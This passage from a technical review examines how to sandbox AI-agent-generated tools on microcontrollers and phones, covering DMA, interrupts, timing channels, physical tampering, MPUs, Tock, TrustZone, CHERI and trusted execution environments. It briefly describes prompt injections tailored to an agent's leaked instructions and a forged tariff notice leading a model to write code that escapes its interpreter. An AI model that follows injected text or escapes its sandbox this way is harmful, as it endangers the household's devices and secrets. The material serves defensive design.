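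Seidler and colleagues conclude that this approach effectively mitigates DMA attacks. Their reasoning is sound, but they measured only its speed and did not try to attack it. The approach made the driver much faster, and one version with DMA reached full speed at the lowest data rate.

Even a legitimate DMA transfer can corrupt memory if it continues after the tool that requested it has stopped. Suppose the watchdog kills the schedule while a sensor is still sending data. The controller frees the schedule's memory and gives it to the valve driver, and the rest of the sensor's data then overwrites part of the valve settings. To prevent this, the firmware must cancel any unfinished transfer before reusing its memory, or restrict DMA writes to firmware-owned buffers and copy the data from there.

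### Interrupts and shared stacks

When a button is pressed or a packet arrives, the peripheral sends the processor an interrupt. The processor pauses the current program and jumps to a handler, which usually runs with full privileges and delays less urgent work. A generated tool might reasonably need to react to a button, but letting it supply the handler would be dangerous. If the handler entered an endless loop with other interrupts switched off, the scheduler would never run again. Seidler and colleagues point out that even a division by zero in the handler could leave the device unable to restart without external hardware.

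They solve this by splitting the work into levels, each of which can interrupt those below it.

1. A short handler from the manufacturer reads the data from the device and puts the event in a queue.
2. The firmware's own follow-up work runs next. Part of it checks which tools may see the event, since several peripherals can share one interrupt line.
3. The tool's follow-up function runs with a copy of the data in its linear memory.
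4. The tool's ordinary code continues.

The tool never runs in the first two levels, so it can't delay the manufacturer's emergency routines. With a trusted runtime, the reaction was about as fast as with native code behind the MPU. The first handler took less than 25 microseconds.

Too many interrupts can slow a tool even if it has no rights to the interrupt handler. If a loose wire triggered 10,000 interrupts a second and each took 25 microseconds to handle, they would take up a quarter of the processor's time. The firmware should count interrupts and switch off any source that exceeds a limit.

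Sandboxes can also affect each other through a shared stack. Bai and colleagues let several OmniWasm sandboxes run one after another in the same thread, which saves the memory of separate stacks and speeds up messages between them. But if one sandbox doesn't return, its caller has to wait, and the shared stack must be large enough for the longest chain of calls. On a chip without hardware protection, a stack that grows too far overwrites whatever lies next to it.

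An interrupt can also overflow a tool's stack. A Cortex-M processor saves eight registers on the current stack before it runs the handler. If the tool has only a few bytes of stack left, the registers don't fit and the processor writes past the end. A runtime can prevent this by limiting the depth of function calls and keeping some stack space in reserve. This is fairly easy for interpreters because they manage the tool's calls themselves. For compiled code, an MPU region that forbids access just below the stack is more dependable, and some newer Arm chips have a register that sets the stack's limit.

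### A compromised operating system

A software sandbox restricts the tool but not the operating system, which can read and change everything in the sandbox. On a microcontroller, the drivers, network code and scheduler normally share one memory, so an attacker who exploits a single overflow in the radio driver has compromised the whole operating system. CertrBPF's proof assumes that this surrounding code is correct.

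The attacker could then read the household's messages and the key for the model's server. They could also give the schedule a false temperature, so that it heats an empty house even though the schedule itself works correctly. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a danger specific to agents, which is that an attacker who obtains even part of an agent's instructions can tailor prompt injections to them, for instance by using the names of the agent's real tools. On a larger device that runs its own model, an attacker might also reconstruct earlier text from the model's stored intermediate state.

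Encryption protects messages in transit, but the controller must decrypt them to use them, and it keeps its key in the same memory. Software can only reduce what there is to steal. The server can issue a key that expires within hours and allows only requests from this heating agent. The controller can delete messages after handling them, and the agent's instructions can stay on the server. Keeping a secret from the operating system requires hardware that the operating system can't override, such as a separate secure area of the chip or a trusted execution environment.

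### Timing and other side channels

A side channel reveals information through something other than a program's output, such as how long the program takes or how much power it uses. If the controller compares a four-digit service code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit, a longer wait means more digits were right. A sandboxed tool that can call this function and read a clock could measure the difference. A comparison that always takes the same time prevents this.

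Two tools can also use timing to get around a rule. Suppose the controller bars the schedule tool from sending messages after it has read the thermometer. Immediately afterwards, the controller runs a second tool that may contact the service firm. The schedule tool could run for 1 millisecond when the house is occupied and 45 when it is empty, and the second tool could infer which from its own start time. Both tools would stay within their permissions. At one run a minute, this channel could carry 1,440 bits a day. The firmware can close most of it by starting each tool at a fixed time and giving tools a clock that counts only whole seconds. This adds some idle time, which is acceptable in a heating controller.

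If the controller sends an encrypted report whenever the boiler starts, a neighbour with no tool on the device can record its radio traffic and learn the household's routine from the timing of the messages. Sending reports at fixed intervals would avoid this.

Software isolation can also fail on more powerful processors, which predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the outcome is known. Spectre attacks can use the traces left by wrong predictions to read memory that a bounds check should have protected. Wasmtime includes defences against these attacks. Most microcontrollers are too simple to execute far ahead, so the problem mainly affects phones and Linux boards.

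It is unclear how much a tool on a microcontroller could learn from timing. The systems described so far come with measurements of speed and memory but not of such leaks, and the examples here are based on how the devices work, not on tests with agents. Stronger isolation hardware doesn't necessarily help. The design by Abdollahi and colleagues relies on Arm's newest protections but is not meant to protect against side channels in the processor. Some chips have cryptographic circuits that limit leaks through timing or power use, but these protect only the calculations done inside them.

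### A person holding the device

Someone who can open the controller's case may be able to connect to its debugging port and copy the flash memory, including the Wi-Fi password. With better equipment, they could briefly disturb the chip's power supply to cause a processor error. If the error affects the instruction that rejects a program with a bad signature, the controller accepts the program. This attack doesn't require a bug, and a mathematical proof about the code doesn't rule it out, because the processor has not executed the code as written.

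Buil and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access, and Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. This is reasonable for many devices inside a home, such as a boiler, because an intruder who can reach the device can switch it off by hand and has little reason to attack its sandbox. But the assumption is a poor one for an electricity meter, an outdoor lock or a rented appliance, where someone with physical access may have a reason to tamper with the device.

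Programmers can make it harder to bypass a signature check by disturbing the power supply if they run the check twice, at unpredictable moments, so that one disturbance is not enough. They can also limit what an attacker gains by opening one device. If every controller uses the same secret key to check new programs, an attacker who extracts it from one can produce programs that all of them will accept. If each has its own key, the attacker gains only one controller, which the supplier can block. Encrypting the flash helps only if the chip's hardware can keep the encryption key where an attacker can't read it. The useful hardware features are a lock on the debugging port, protected key storage and sensors that detect an abnormal supply voltage.

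### Errors that stay inside the tool

Even a sandbox that works perfectly doesn't protect a tool from its own memory errors. *AndroWasm* (2026) cites research by Lehmann and colleagues, who found that overflows and similar errors in C and C++ programs often remain exploitable after compilation to WebAssembly. An overflow in the schedule could change its target temperature, as described earlier.

An attacker may also be able to change which function the tool calls. The runtime checks the type of an indirect call, but several functions in the tool's table may have the expected type. WAMR's *Security Feature* acknowledges that attackers can still misuse existing code in this way. If the schedule has `heat_to(temperature)` and `set_frost_limit(temperature)` in its table, corrupted data could make it call the wrong one, and the runtime would allow the call because both functions have the same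 type.

An MPU or MMU would not catch this error either, because every address lies within the tool's own region. CHERI, an experimental kind of processor that attaches limits to each pointer, could catch an overflow from one object into another. On existing chips, the best remedy is to have the model write the schedule in a different language, such as Rust instead of C. The compiler on the server will then reject most code that could cause such errors, or add checks to it. This is one of the easier improvements for an agent's developer, since nobody has to rewrite old code. Starting each run with fresh memory also helps, because any corruption disappears when the run ends.

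### The case for software alone

Defenders of software isolation can accept most of this and still argue that it is good enough. Their case is strongest for bugs in the runtime, the compiler and the host functions, because these are programming mistakes that developers can reduce. A small runtime leaves less room for them, Rust prevents most memory errors in the runtime itself, and CertrBPF shows that it is possible to prove an entire interpreter for microcontrollers correct.

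These methods work, but recent bugs show the limits of each. A runtime can be small because it does less checking. WAMR has an optional "mini-loader" that saves space by not checking a module's integrity. In a 2022 forum discussion, P1umer (2022) argued for hardening it or turning it off, because it leaves the signature as the device's only protection against a malicious module. Rust doesn't prevent logic errors. Wasmtime is written in Rust, and according to *security and correctness in wasmtime* (2022), its developers also have outside libraries reviewed for "unsafe" sections, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Most of the April flaws found with language models were nevertheless in Wasmtime's compilers, which can produce faulty machine code without breaking any of Rust's rules. stack.watch also lists a race in Wasmtime's network code that let a program send data to addresses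 it was only supposed to receive from. Proofs also have to be kept up to date with the code, and the one for Cranelift was not.

Defenders of software isolation also argue that even an imperfect sandbox is a large improvement over native code with no isolation, which is often the alternative on devices without an MPU. Bai and colleagues note that memory protection is not widely used on microcontrollers, and Seidler and colleagues point out that industrial controllers may run for decades. If such a controller lacks an MPU, an update can't add one, but it can add an interpreter.

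Hardware protection also depends on the software that configures it. TickTock reports bugs in Tock that let applications take over the operating system even though it already used an MPU. A chip with an MPU is therefore not necessarily safer than a well-tested interpreter.

The case for using software isolation alone is fairly convincing for the heating schedule. The schedule can run in a small interpreter, call a few host functions with simple arguments and never touch DMA or an interrupt handler. If it escaped the interpreter, an attacker could control the boiler and learn the Wi-Fi password, but a separate cut-out should keep the boiler from overheating. The case is much weaker if the chip also holds the supplier's pricing model or a key that gives access to other people's controllers, because those need protection from the operating system and from whoever holds the device.

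| Failure | What software can do | Hardware that would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Software can remove** | | |
| Unchecked machine code from another computer | Load only bytecode, and validate it on the device | MPU, with the tool unprivileged |
| A tool that controls DMA | Keep the controller's settings in trusted code | Filter between DMA and memory |
| A tool's code in an interrupt handler | Use a short trusted handler and run the tool afterwards | Separate privilege levels |
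| **Software can reduce** | | |
| Bugs in the interpreter or compiler | Testing, Rust, updates; a proof can remove some kinds entirely | MPU or MMU around the runtime |
| Bugs in host functions and drivers | Simple arguments, checked copies, drivers inside the sandbox | MPU around each driver |
| Overflow of a shared stack | Limits on call depth, with space in reserve | MPU region or stack-limit register |
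| Leaks through timing | Fixed start times, coarse clocks, constant-time code | Protected cryptographic circuits, for keys only |
| Memory errors inside a tool | Safer languages, fresh memory for each run | CHERI |
| **Software cannot reach** | | |
| A compromised operating system that reads the sandbox | Only limit the secrets on the device | Secure area or trusted execution environment |
| A person who reads the flash or disturbs the power | Only limit the value of one device's secrets and repeat important checks | Debug lock, protected keys, voltage sensors |

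## What protection can a microcontroller's hardware add?

If a bug removes the bounds check from the heating controller's WebAssembly runtime, a circuit in the processor can still block a stray write to the relay. Many cheap chips have such a circuit, called a memory protection unit. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that device makers use it as much to find out whose code caused a fault as for security. Many newer Arm chips also have TrustZone-M, which splits the chip into a secure and a non-secure half. CHERI, which puts limits on every pointer, is far more precise but has barely reached the market.

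### Dividing memory with an MPU

Each region in the MPU's list has a start address, a size and a set of rights. The processor checks the list as it carries out each instruction, so the check takes no extra time. If no region allows a memory access, the processor raises a fault and jumps to the operating system's kernel.

Only the kernel can change the list of memory regions a tool can access, because the kernel runs in privileged mode and tools run in unprivileged mode. When a tool needs something outside those regions, it makes a system call, an instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to an address the kernel has set.

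The heating controller's likely processor, a Cortex-M4, follows Arm's Armv7-M design, which allows up to eight regions. According to Rindisbacher and colleagues, a region's size must be a power of two and at least 32 bytes, and its start address must be a multiple of its size. Each region is divided into eight equal subregions, and the kernel can switch off any of them. Bai and colleagues explain that the newer Armv8-M design can support 16 or more regions and drops the power-of-two rule.

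RISC-V processors have an equivalent called physical memory protection (PMP), often with 16 entries. It is more flexible about where regions start and how large they are. But one common type of entry specifies only the end of a region and takes the start from the previous entry, so a standalone region can use two entries.

Suppose the controller runs its agent runtime and a downloaded radiator-valve driver as separate unprivileged programs. The driver is native code and controls the valve through a serial port. The table shows one way to fit both programs into an Armv7-M chip's regions.

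| Memory | Size needed | Region | Runtime's rights | Driver's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime's code (flash) | 200 KB | 256 KB, 7 of 8 subregions on | Read, execute | None |
| Runtime's data and stack (RAM) | 72 KB | 64 KB and 8 KB | Read, write | None |
| Driver's code (flash) | 12 KB | 16 KB, 6 of 8 subregions on | None | Read, execute |
| Driver's data (RAM) | 5 KB | 8 KB, 5 of 8 subregions on | None | Read, write |
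| Driver's stack (RAM) | 2 KB | 2 KB | None | Read, write |
| Valve's serial port | 4 KB | 4 KB | None | Read, write |

The runtime can read 224 KB of flash, 24 KB more than it needs, so the developer has to leave the extra space empty or fill it with something harmless. The runtime's data takes two regions because a single region would have to be 128 KB and could start at only two places in the chip's 256 KB of RAM.

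The driver's memory fits better. Its stack can occupy the last 2 KB of the 8 KB block that holds its data, with an inaccessible 1 KB gap between the two. The stack grows downwards on these chips, so a small overflow runs into the gap and causes a fault instead of silently overwriting the driver's data.

The MPU doesn't track which program is running, so the kernel has to rewrite its list of regions at every switch. The kernel loads three regions for the runtime, then replaces them with four for the driver. Adding more tools therefore doesn't use up the regions, but a single complicated tool can. If the valve driver also needs a timer, a position sensor, a buffer it shares with the runtime and a shared code library, it fills all eight. A separate lookup table would need a ninth. The developer could merge two neighbouring regions, which would give the driver access to whatever lies between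 them, or have the kernel read the table for the driver, which would require a system call each time.

Even with regions to spare, an MPU can't give a tool access to the relay's pin alone, because the smallest region covers eight 32-bit registers and a single register can control 32 pins. The kernel should therefore still switch the relay. A tool also shouldn't have direct access to a peripheral that can perform DMA, because DMA bypasses the MPU.

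Rewriting the list takes little time. On a board with the nRF52840 chip, Rindisbacher and colleagues found that the Tock operating system took an average of 91 clock cycles to set up the MPU, or 1.4 microseconds at 64 MHz. A program's switch to the kernel and back took 32,640 cycles, about half a millisecond, so nearly all of that time went on other work. That delay doesn't matter for a valve that moves a few times an hour, but it would use up half the time available to a motor controller that has to make a correction every millisecond.

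An MPU can confine the damage from an overflow in the valve driver, a compiler bug that leaves out a bounds check, or an escape from a WebAssembly runtime, as long as the code at fault runs unprivileged. It doesn't confine the damage from bugs in the kernel, which on many devices includes the radio driver.

### Tock: an MPU with a safer kernel

Tock addresses this weakness by using the MPU for applications and the Rust programming language for drivers. Levy, Campbell and colleagues (2017) presented it for low-power chips, many of which had 64 KB of RAM or less. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Tock* that the system now runs on tens of millions of computers, mostly in small security chips that check a laptop's or server's software as it starts.

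Tock divides its software into three main kinds:

- Processes are applications in any language. The kernel doesn't trust them, confines each with the MPU and can interrupt them at any time.
- Capsules are drivers and other extensions inside the kernel. Developers must write them in the safe part of Rust, so the compiler rejects code that could reach another capsule's memory. This protection uses no MPU regions and almost no processing time.
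- The core kernel sets up the MPU and handles the hardware directly. Its developers may use "unsafe" Rust, which the compiler can't fully check.

A radiator-valve driver written as a process could crash without affecting the thermostat. It would be faster as a capsule, but the kernel can't interrupt capsules, so an endless loop in one would stop the whole device.

Tock also prevents a process from exhausting the kernel's memory. If a heating schedule sets hundreds of timers, the kernel records them in a part of the schedule's own memory block that the schedule can't access, called a grant. The schedule can run out of memory this way, but it can't make other processes run out.

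Tock's most useful feature for generated tools is probably that it can load new processes without restarting. The kernel checks a process's structure and signature before running it. An agent's developer could compile each schedule on a server and send only that program to the device, leaving the rest of the firmware unchanged.

Some companies have found Tock difficult to use. Its system calls start an operation and return immediately, which saves energy but complicates simple programs. For example, waiting for a reply with a time limit can take half a dozen calls. The computer maker Oxide stopped using Tock after a few months for this reason and wrote its own operating system, Hubris. Tock has since added a call that makes simpler libraries easier to build, and a model that writes tools for Tock would need such a library.

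Rust also protects less well against malicious code than against mistakes. Amar and colleagues note that the Rust compiler has known bugs that let supposedly safe code break the language's rules, and that it isn't claimed to stop people who exploit them deliberately. A generated tool should therefore run as a process, never as a capsule. Even so, CHERIoT (2025), a rival project, calls Tock the gold standard for security on embedded devices without CHERI hardware.

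### Seven bugs in Tock's isolation

When Rindisbacher and colleagues tried to verify Tock, they found five new bugs in the code that configures the MPU and two in the code that handles interrupts. Six of the seven broke isolation.

One bug came from the MPU's size rules. Suppose a tool asks for 6,700 bytes and the kernel needs 1,492 for its grant. The total is exactly 8,192 bytes, a power of two, so Tock sets aside a block of that size. The MPU can open the block only in steps of 512 bytes, so Tock gives the tool access to 7,168 bytes, the last 468 of which belong to the kernel. Tock's developers had added a check for this kind of overlap, but it wasn't enough.

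Another bug was simpler and more serious: the code that starts a process didn't take the processor out of privileged mode, so the process could bypass the MPU entirely. A third bug let a malicious application crash the kernel by requesting a carefully chosen amount of memory. All three are errors of logic or arithmetic that Rust doesn't prevent.

TickTock, the researchers' version of Tock, separates the calculation of process memory from the MPU's size rules. The kernel first calls the MPU code to find out which regions are possible, then places the grant after them, so the kernel's record of where a process ends can no longer differ from the MPU's. The developers wrote about 3,600 lines of specifications for 22,000 lines of Rust. Flux, an automatic checker, confirms that a process can access its own code, stack, data and heap, and nothing else.

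Checking the whole project takes about three minutes, so developers can repeat it after every change. This makes a proof less likely to become outdated as the code changes, which happened with Wasmtime's compiler. TickTock's full switch between a process and the kernel was 0.3% slower than Tock's, and some memory operations were up to 50% faster.

The proof still depends on Flux, the Rust compiler, the researchers' description of the hardware and 125 functions that Flux doesn't check against their specifications. The assurance is somewhat weaker for RISC-V devices. The proof covers interrupts only on Arm processors, and the researchers tested the RISC-V version only in an emulator because they had trouble obtaining boards that Tock supports.

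### TrustZone-M: a secure and a non-secure world

The kernel controls the MPU, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch the MPU off. TrustZone-M protects part of an Arm chip even from the kernel.

When the chip starts, trusted code in the secure world assigns memory, peripherals and interrupts to one world or the other, then starts the ordinary firmware in the non-secure world. Non-secure code can't access secure memory, even in privileged mode. It can call secure functions only at entry points that the secure code has marked with a special instruction, so it can't jump past a check into the middle of a function. Many of these chips also have filters outside the processor core that apply the same division to DMA.

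This suits the heating controller's relay. The developer could put the relay, the thermometer, the frost thermostat and the limit of three switch-ons an hour in the secure world. The agent runtime, network code and tools would run in the non-secure world.

1. A schedule asks the non-secure firmware to turn on the boiler.
2. The firmware calls a secure function, `request_boiler(on)`.
3. The secure function checks the relay's recent history and the current temperature.
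4. If the request is within the limits, the function switches the relay. Otherwise, it returns a refusal.

If an attacker then takes over the entire non-secure operating system through a bug in the radio driver, the relay's limits still hold and the frost thermostat keeps working. None of the software measures described earlier provides this protection. But the attacker can still request any action within the limits, such as heating an empty house.

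TrustZone-M can also protect keys. The secure world can use the controller's login key to prove the controller's identity to the model's server without passing the key to the non-secure world. An attacker in the non-secure world can misuse the key while in control of the device but can't copy it for use elsewhere. Buil and colleagues class TrustZone as a safebox for this reason.

The secure functions can introduce confused-deputy bugs, because secure code can access both worlds. For example, if a function writes a status report to an address its caller chooses and doesn't check that address, an attacker can pass the location of the relay's switching counter. The function will then overwrite the counter that the secure world uses to enforce its limit. Arm's processors have an instruction that reports which world an address belongs to, but the programmer has to add the check.

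TrustZone-M does little to separate tools from one another. If the schedule, the valve driver and a program that summarises energy use all run in the non-secure world, it doesn't stop them from overwriting each other's memory. Moving them all into the secure world would be worse, because the keys are there too. Amar and colleagues criticise designs based on MPUs or TrustZone for such coarse isolation. However, an MPU and TrustZone-M work well together. The MPU can separate the tools in the non-secure world, while TrustZone-M protects the relay's limits if the kernel that controls the MPU fails.

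The main drawback is a second piece of firmware, which needs its own flash, RAM and updates. The hardware itself has become cheap. *nRF54LC10A SoC features Cortex-M33, RISC-V coprocessor, Bluetooth LE, Thread and Zigbee* (Mendoza, 2026) describes an entry-level chip for cost-sensitive devices. The chip has an MPU, TrustZone, protected key storage, tamper detection and 192 KB of RAM, which is less RAM than the heating controller has. The older nRF52840 has an MPU but no TrustZone.

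### CHERI: limits on every pointer

CHERI attaches limits to each pointer instead of to each program. An ordinary pointer is a number, and a program can use any number as a pointer. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, contains an address, the lower and upper limits of the memory it covers, and permissions such as read or write. The processor checks the address against these limits and permissions whenever a program uses the pointer.

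A hidden tag bit marks each capability as genuine. A program can weaken a capability, for example by narrowing its limits, but can't strengthen it. If the program overwrites part of a capability as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

Suppose the firmware gives the heating schedule a read-only capability for a 16-byte temperature record. The schedule can read bytes 0 to 15, but the processor stops it from reading byte 16 or changing byte 3. Even if the schedule contains the relay's address, it can't use that address to access the relay, because it can't turn the number into a capability.

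CHERI also narrows the gap that CertrBPF's proof leaves around host functions. A schedule can't make the message function send the Wi-Fi password by passing the password's address, because it has to pass a capability it already holds, and it holds none for the password. The schedule could still get the password sent if the message function accepts a name or number and looks up the data under its own rights.

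CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, with an operating system designed alongside it. CHERIoT has no MPU, so all isolation depends on capabilities. It also catches the use of freed memory. Every eight bytes of the heap have a bit that shows whether the firmware has freed them. When a program loads a capability for freed memory, the processor clears the capability's tag. A separate circuit searches memory for such capabilities, and the firmware reuses the freed space only after the search.

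Developers divide a CHERIoT device's software into compartments, each with its own code, data and list of functions it may call. Calls between compartments go through a small trusted program called the switcher, which checks each call and wipes the parts of the stack that might hold leftover data. Once the device has started, no part of the operating system, including the switcher, can access all of memory.

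Amar and colleagues measured the overhead on an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) running at 33 MHz with 256 KB of memory.

| Cost | CHERIoT | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | About 4.5% more | Processor with a 16-entry PMP |
| Running time on CoreMark | 20.65% longer | Similar RISC-V processor without CHERI |
| Call to another compartment | 209 cycles (6.3 µs) | Ordinary function call, 6 cycles |
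| Same call with 256 bytes of stack in use | 452 cycles (13.7 µs) | – |
| Memory for each added compartment | 83 bytes | Tock process, 164 bytes |
| Basic operating system | 25.9 KB of code, 3.7 KB of data | – |

The slowdown on CoreMark is substantial, but the design trades speed for a smaller chip area. For example, its memory connection takes two steps to load one capability, which accounts for about 8 percentage points of the slowdown. The low memory overhead matters more for a device with several tools. Eighty compartments would add less than 7 KB, excluding their code and data, and the developer would never run out of regions.

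The researchers also built a complete system similar to a small agent's device, but without an agent. A JavaScript program connected to a server over an encrypted link and flashed lights when it received a notification. The system had 13 compartments and used 243 KB of memory. To test recovery, the researchers sent a network message that crashed the TCP/IP code. The system restarted that compartment in 0.27 seconds and took another 12 seconds to reconnect to the server. On a heating controller, the frost thermostat could keep running during the restart and reconnection.

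CHERIoT requires less rewriting of existing code than a system based entirely on Rust would. A widely used TCP/IP library ran on it unmodified, although the researchers wrote 1,700 lines around the library to isolate it properly. The build tools also list everything each compartment can access. If an update to the valve driver added network access, the device's maker could spot this before shipping it.

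CHERIoT is harder to use for generated tools, because it fixes its compartments when the developer builds the firmware. It can't give a newly compiled schedule its own compartment after the device has shipped. The schedule would have to run in an interpreter that already has a compartment, as the JavaScript program did in the test. A bug in that interpreter could affect only what its compartment can reach.

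CHERI's protection also depends on correct hardware. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports around 30 bugs in one CHERIoT processor, nearly all in the parts added for CHERI. Some were exploitable and broke the rule that a capability can never become stronger. The designers had fixed the bugs or were still discussing them when the paper came out. Such bugs are a good reason to verify a processor before manufacturing it, since a firmware update can't repair a faulty circuit.

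### Can anyone buy a CHERI microcontroller?

In late 2026, CHERI microcontrollers still seem to be in early sampling and preparation for production. Amar and colleagues had expected commercial chips in 2025. SCI Semiconductor, the British company where several of them work, planned to show the first samples of its ICENI chip at a trade fair in March 2026 (Embedded Computing Design, 2026). In September, the company raised £5 million to increase production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). But in November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as "developing" the chips.

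Another company, Codasip, licenses CHERI processor designs to chipmakers and plans to offer complete chips and FPGAs (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). Developers can already try CHERIoT on an FPGA board, but such boards are too expensive to put in thermostats. The maker of a heating controller that has to ship this winter should plan to use an MPU, possibly with TrustZone-M.

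### What the ESP32 chips offer

MimiClaw, zclaw, PycoClaw and ESPClaw run on Espressif's ESP32 family, which is popular because the chips are cheap and have built-in Wi-Fi. These chips lack TrustZone-M because they don't use Arm processors. Their other protection hardware varies considerably between models.

| Chip | Processor | Protection hardware | Protection in Espressif's standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
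| ESP32 | Xtensa | Access rights based on process numbers, for some memory | None between tasks |
| ESP32-S3 | Xtensa | Permission controls and two "worlds" | Code is read-only; data can't run as code |
| ESP32-C3 | RISC-V | 16-entry PMP, permission controls and two "worlds" | Same as ESP32-S3 |
| ESP32-C6 | RISC-V | 16-entry PMP, plus access filters for peripherals and DMA | Same as ESP32-S3; separate secure area optional |

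With the default protection on the newer chips, an attacker who overflows a buffer in MimiClaw's code for parsing replies can't simply put machine code in the buffer and run it. But they may still be able to change data or misuse code already on the chip.

This default also conflicts with loading compiled tools. A schedule that arrives over the network is data until the device runs it, so a developer has to relax or switch off the protection to load machine code into RAM. Interpreted tools don't have this problem, because the processor never runs their bytecode directly.

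Espressif's version of FreeRTOS doesn't give each task its own memory regions. The company has published a separate framework that divides the firmware of an ESP32-C3 or S3 into a protected part and a user part. A newer framework, ESP-TEE, creates a secure area on the C6 and some later chips. Both can protect keys from an agent, much as TrustZone-M does, but they don't separate one tool from another, and a developer has to choose to use them. An agent built with Espressif's default settings therefore leaves most of the chip's protection hardware unused.

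On a C3 or C6, a developer could write a small kernel that reloads the PMP for each tool. This would take considerable work, partly because Espressif supplies its Wi-Fi driver mainly as compiled code written to run with broad access to the chip. It would be easier to keep Espressif's software in privileged mode and run only the generated tools in unprivileged mode. That would protect the Wi-Fi password from a faulty tool but not from a faulty Wi-Fi driver.

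### Running a sandbox inside an MPU region

A memory protection unit (MPU) works best as a second barrier around a software sandbox. The developer puts the interpreter and the tool's bytecode and memory in one unprivileged program, and turns host functions into system calls. The interpreter then checks the tool's memory accesses, and the MPU checks all memory accesses made by the interpreter.

An eBPF schedule fits easily, using five regions and about 6 KB in total. The verified interpreter that Zandberg and colleagues measured has 1,378 bytes of code, so it fits in a 2 KB region. A second 2 KB region can hold the schedule's bytecode. The schedule's registers and stack take 624 bytes, which fit in 1 KB, and the interpreter's own stack might need another 1 KB. A 16-byte temperature record goes in the smallest possible region, which is 32 bytes.

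WebAssembly takes more memory. A treVM capsule that reads a sensor needs about 80 KB of RAM, which a 64 KB region and a 16 KB region can cover. The runtime's code needs at least one more region in flash, and its stack may need another.

Suppose a forged tariff notice leads the model to write a schedule that exploits a bug in the interpreter. The schedule gets past the interpreter's check and tries to write to the relay's register. That address is outside the program's MPU regions, so the processor raises a fault and the kernel stops the program. To reach the relay, the attacker would also need a bug in the kernel or in one of its system calls. OmniWasm doesn't provide this second check, because its MPU check replaces the software check.

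The two barriers can still share a weakness. An eBPF interpreter has a list of permitted addresses, and the kernel has a list of MPU regions. If a developer generates both from one manifest and that manifest includes the relay's register by mistake, neither barrier will stop the schedule from accessing it. The kernel should therefore have a fixed list of addresses that no tool may use, even if its manifest permits them.

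Both barriers also rely on the kernel's system calls to check their arguments, and neither replaces the relay's switching limit.

Tests by Seidler and colleagues showed that crossing two barriers takes longer than crossing one, but the extra time hardly matters for a tool that makes few calls. Suppose each call from a heating schedule takes about half a millisecond, as long as Tock's complete switch to the kernel and back. A schedule that makes three calls a minute would then spend about 1.5 milliseconds of each minute on them.

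None of these overheads for Tock, CHERIoT or an MPU around WebAssembly was measured with an agent. An agent might load new tools far more often than these systems are designed for, or write tools that make many unnecessary calls, and nobody seems to have tested how much overhead that would add.

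## What do trusted execution environments add on phones and larger boards?

Phones and Linux boards already keep programs apart with an MMU, but the operating system that controls the MMU can read everything on the device. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents even the operating system can't read or change. It mainly protects the code inside it from the rest of the device.

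Suppose the household replaces its heating controller with a hub, a Linux board with enough memory to run a small language model. The hub holds the agent runtime, the language model and the energy supplier's pricing model, which the supplier doesn't want anyone to copy. Linux can stop a tool from accessing the pricing model, but it can't stop a person or malware that controls Linux itself.

### TrustZone suits a manufacturer's own services

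Most Arm phones have a TEE. TrustZone splits the processor into a normal world, which runs Android, and a secure world, much as TrustZone-M does on a microcontroller. Phone makers use the secure world for small services such as storing keys, checking a user's identity and enforcing copy protection on films.

*Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) describes the secure world as static, because the manufacturer typically decides in advance which programs run there. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that its share of memory is fixed too. The two language models they tested take up 437 and 773 MB. To run one in the secure world, a phone maker would have to permanently withhold that much memory from Android, even if nobody used the agent.

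Manufacturers also have a good reason to keep other developers out of the secure world. As on a microcontroller, it can read the normal world's memory, so a flaw in a program running there can put the whole phone at risk.

### Android's protected virtual machines

Android lets apps start a protected virtual machine, a small separate system for sensitive work. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from Android using a second round of address translation. Android's tables translate a program's address into an intermediate one, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into a physical address in memory. If the hypervisor's tables for Android don't map a page of memory, Android's kernel can't access it. Android and the virtual machine can share memory only if both allow it.

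On a Pixel 8, Kuhne and colleagues found a Google service that starts a protected virtual machine to generate a cryptographic key pair and passes only the public key to an Android app. Google also advertises protected virtual machines as a way to compile software updates in isolation from Android.

This would be a strong barrier around a generated tool, because a tool that exploited a bug in its own kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. As a place for secrets it has three weaknesses, according to Kuhne and colleagues:

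- Everything depends on the hypervisor's tables, so one wrong entry could expose a protected machine's memory to Android.
- The hypervisor can read Android and all the protected machines. It also ships with Android, so the operating system's vendor controls it.
- Phone makers have reasons to leave Android's memory unencrypted, including speed and battery life. If they do encrypt it, everything in the normal world shares one key.

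### Realms and their monitor

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds two worlds to TrustZone's existing two. The realm world runs protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, and the root world runs the firmware that controls the other worlds. The firmware assigns each block of memory, typically 4 KB, to one world and records the assignment in a list that only it can change. The hardware checks this list at every memory access and blocks any access the assignment doesn't allow.

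| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world (Android or Linux) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hypervisor in the normal world still controls when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but it must do so through the Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of trusted firmware.

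1. The hypervisor picks some free memory and offers it to the monitor.
2. The monitor has the root firmware reassign that memory to the realm world. From then on, Linux can't read it.
3. The monitor loads the realm's first program and computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement.
4. The monitor sets up the realm's address tables, which also keep realms away from each other.
5. When the realm shuts down, the monitor wipes the memory before returning it.

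This removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base and leaves a monitor of about 27,000, by Abdollahi and colleagues' count. CCA can also encrypt each realm's memory with a different key. According to *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), which uses CCA to protect containers, this keeps realms' data separate even when one realm reuses memory another has released.

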